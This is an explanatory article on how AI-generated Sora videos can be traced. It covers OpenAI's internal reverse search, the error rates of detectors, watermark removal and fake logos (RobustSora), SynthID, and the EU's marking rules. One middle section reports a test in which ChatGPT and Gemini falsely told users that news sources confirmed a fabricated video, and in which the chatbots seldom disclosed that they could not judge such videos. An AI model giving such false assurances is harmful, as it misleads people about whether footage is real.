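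OpenAI did not say what threshold it used, how long it kept clips in the store, or whether the store included videos made through the API. In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI used the broader phrase "internal detection tools", which could also cover software that looks for signs of AI without comparing clips.

The Washington Post instead reported that OpenAI embedded invisible authenticity markers in Sora videos and had an internal system that could detect them "with high accuracy". OpenAI used that phrase to describe its image and audio search, shortly after a sentence about "invisible provenance signals", and the Post may have conflated the two. OpenAI's May 2026 list of its past work on watermarks supports this reading, because it included the visible watermarks in Sora and an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning system, but no invisible watermark in Sora.

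A detector for an invisible watermark doesn't need a store of past videos, so it would keep working after OpenAI deleted every clip. OpenAI could also share it with platforms without giving them access to users' videos.

### Why "high accuracy" needs numbers

OpenAI gave no error rates with its claim of high accuracy. A hypothetical example shows how much depends on them.

Suppose a platform checks 1 million clips, of which 10,000 (1%) come from Sora. The tool recognizes 99% of the Sora clips (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 9,900 Sora clips and miss 100, but it would also flag 9,900 of the 990,000 other clips. Half of its flags would be wrong, although it would classify 99% of all clips correctly, the same share as a tool that never flagged anything.

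More generally, if b is the share of clips that come from Sora, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose OpenAI's investigators receive 1,000 suspicious clips, and half of them are from Sora. The same tool would correctly flag 495 of the Sora clips and wrongly flag 5 of the others, so 99% of its flags would be right. The tool could therefore be useful to investigators even if it is a poor way to label everything on a platform.

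Investigators can also check a match by playing the two videos side by side, which should remove most false alarms. Some would be harder to resolve. For example, Sora could animate an uploaded picture, so a real photograph might correctly match the opening of a Sora video made from it, even though the photograph was not AI-generated.

OpenAI has since published this kind of figure for the watermark it now adds to ChatGPT's text in the European Union. At a 1% false-positive rate, it reports detection rates from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, measured before it strengthened the signal for some languages. Those rates are modest, but they help readers decide how far to rely on the detector.

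### Will the search work after OpenAI deletes users' data?

A reverse search can match a clip only against data OpenAI still has, so OpenAI may eventually lose its ability to trace Sora clips if it deletes users' Sora data as promised.

Whether a search can still find a match depends on what OpenAI counts as "data associated with your use of Sora". If it deletes both the videos and their fingerprints, the search will find nothing. If it keeps only the fingerprints, a match could still suggest that a clip came from Sora, but investigators would have no original to compare the clip with and might be unable to link it to an account. OpenAI does not mention fingerprints or the search tools in its shutdown notice, or address the question in its current guidance on provenance.

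Keeping the videos indefinitely would create a privacy risk, because many include the faces and voices of people who used the app. But deleting them would remove the best evidence against misleading clips, which would stay in circulation because the people who shared them can keep their copies.

A shared database of fingerprints might have avoided some of this conflict. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes that companies such as OpenAI store perceptual hashes of their users' images in a public database. The design uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. People could search the database without showing the company their images, and the stored hashes would not leak information that could help reconstruct a prompt. The proposal covers only images, and a video version would have to handle far more data. OpenAI instead kept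 its search internal, so nobody else can continue it.

### Asking a chatbot

People without access to OpenAI's search could ask a chatbot whether a video was real. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of how well this worked. Analysts made 20 Sora videos of false claims and used a free tool to produce a copy of each without the logo. They uploaded both versions to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each. Each chatbot gave 40 answers about the videos with the logo and 40 about the copies without it.

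| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% |

The analysts counted a refusal to answer as a failure because it did not tell the user that the video was AI-generated. This is reasonable for measuring useful answers, but a refusal does less harm than a false assurance, which the chatbots also sometimes gave. ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed or were consistent with an unmarked video of a US immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, an event that never happened.

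The logo made most of the difference, and it also seemed to prompt more thorough searches for fact checks. But the test included no real videos, so a chatbot could have scored perfectly by calling everything AI-generated. The results therefore don't measure how well a chatbot separates real footage from fake.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI ..." Felix did not explain why ChatGPT rarely tells users this. ChatGPT disclosed the limitation in only 2.5% of the tests, compared with 10% for Gemini and 13% for Grok.

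Gemini did better with Google's own images. In five further tests, Chomnalez and Marchl removed the visible marks from images made with Google's Nano Banana Pro, and Gemini identified all five as AI-generated. Google adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to such images, and Gemini can check for it. Five images are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results suggest that ChatGPT lacked a similar check when it examined Sora videos.

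### Detectors that learned to look for the logo

A detector is a model that predicts from the content alone whether AI made a video. Researchers train detectors on real and generated clips, hoping they will learn to recognize subtle errors in texture or movement. But if most of the generated clips have a logo, a detector can get good results by learning to spot the logo instead.

In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested ten detectors for this weakness. They collected 3,000 real videos and 3,500 generated ones, including 1,070 from Sora 2 and 500 from the first Sora. They trained the detectors on real videos and on generated ones with their original watermarks, then tested them on generated videos with the visible watermarks removed.

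All ten detectors recognized fewer of the generated videos once the marks were gone, with drops of 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. The strongest detector overall, DuB3D-FF, fell from 78.4% to 69.3%. Wang and colleagues also calculated the change for each generator for four of the ten detectors. The drops were largest for Sora 2 videos, between 11.1 and 13.8 points, which they attributed to Sora 2's unusually prominent watermark.

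Retouching a video can itself disturb the evidence a detector relies on. To test this, the researchers left the watermark alone and retouched a patch of the same size elsewhere in the frame. This lowered recognition by 1.4 to 2.0 points across six detectors. Damage from editing therefore explains only a small part of the drop in recognition after a watermark is removed, and the missing watermark probably explains most of the rest.

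Detectors could also hurt people with genuine footage by flagging it as AI-generated. When Wang and colleagues added a false Sora 2 mark to real videos, eight of the ten detectors became significantly worse at recognizing them as real, by 6.4 to 9.0 points. DuB3D-FF wrongly flagged about 22% of real videos, up from about 14%. The false mark stayed in one place, whereas Sora 2's logo moved, so a more faithful imitation might have had a different effect. Still, someone who wanted to discredit a real video of a protest could add a logo to mislead both viewers and software.

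When the researchers also trained two of the best detectors on examples of removed and false marks, both improved somewhat, recovering 3 to 4 points on each test.

These error rates are far too high for checking everything on a platform, even before anyone tampers with a logo. At the rates it had for unmarked AI videos and clean real ones, DuB3D-FF would find 6,930 of the 10,000 Sora clips in the earlier hypothetical, but it would also flag about 135,000 of the other clips. If those were all real, only about one flag in twenty would be correct. A correct flag would show that AI made the video but wouldn't identify Sora as the source.

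### SynthID came too late for Sora

An invisible watermark avoids some of these problems because its detector looks for a signal that the generator deliberately added. Such watermarks were already widely used when Sora 2 came out. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google had used SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames, and that a variant was available to outside partners.

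OpenAI adopted SynthID for images on 19 May 2026, about three weeks after the Sora app closed, and extended it to audio on 31 July. In its announcement, OpenAI said it adopted the watermark because metadata can be lost, a reason that would have applied equally to Sora.

The company also opened a public checker, which at first accepted only images. OpenAI added audio in July and listed PDFs by 21 November. It marks video "NA" in its table of formats and notes that Sora is discontinued.

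Uploading a still frame or the soundtrack from a Sora clip would not help either. The checker looks for SynthID and signed metadata, but OpenAI never announced SynthID for Sora videos, and a saved frame would not carry over the video's credentials. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, lists older models among the possible reasons for a negative result.

For the formats it covers, the new system is much more open than the search OpenAI used for Sora. Anyone can check a file, developers can build the check into their own software, and newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply for higher limits. It also reveals less about users, whereas a match in OpenAI's store might have led investigators to an account.

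Invisible watermarks can fail too. OpenAI acknowledges that heavy cropping or compression can make them undetectable. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which every video watermark tested failed against attackers who knew how the detector worked. That benchmark did not include SynthID, but its results are a reason not to treat any invisible watermark as permanent.

### Google made the visible logo optional

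Google went further than OpenAI had with Sora 2 in letting customers omit the visible mark. On 14 August 2026 it gave Gemini users a setting to turn off the logo on AI images, videos and music, except in countries where the law requires one. According to TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark*, Google's Josh Woodward called the change a balance between "creative control and safety", since the files would keep SynthID and C2PA metadata.

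OpenAI sold Pro subscribers an exemption from the logo, so their Sora clips carried fewer marks. If one of these clips also lost its metadata, only OpenAI's investigators could trace it. A Google video with no logo or metadata should still contain SynthID, which the public can check for. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that signed-in users can check all three kinds of file in the Gemini app.

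To check a video, viewers have to suspect it first and know which company's checker to use. When a user turns the logo off, Google relies on platforms to read the hidden marks and tell viewers about them.

### Europe now requires hidden marks

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to add machine-readable marks to their output. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026).

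Sora 2 was already on the market, and OpenAI shut down the last access to it in September, before the later deadline. According to the law firm Cobalt, the law doesn't require anyone to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, although the Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible. This is mostly not feasible for Sora videos, because OpenAI can't add a mark to copies that other people have already saved and reposted.
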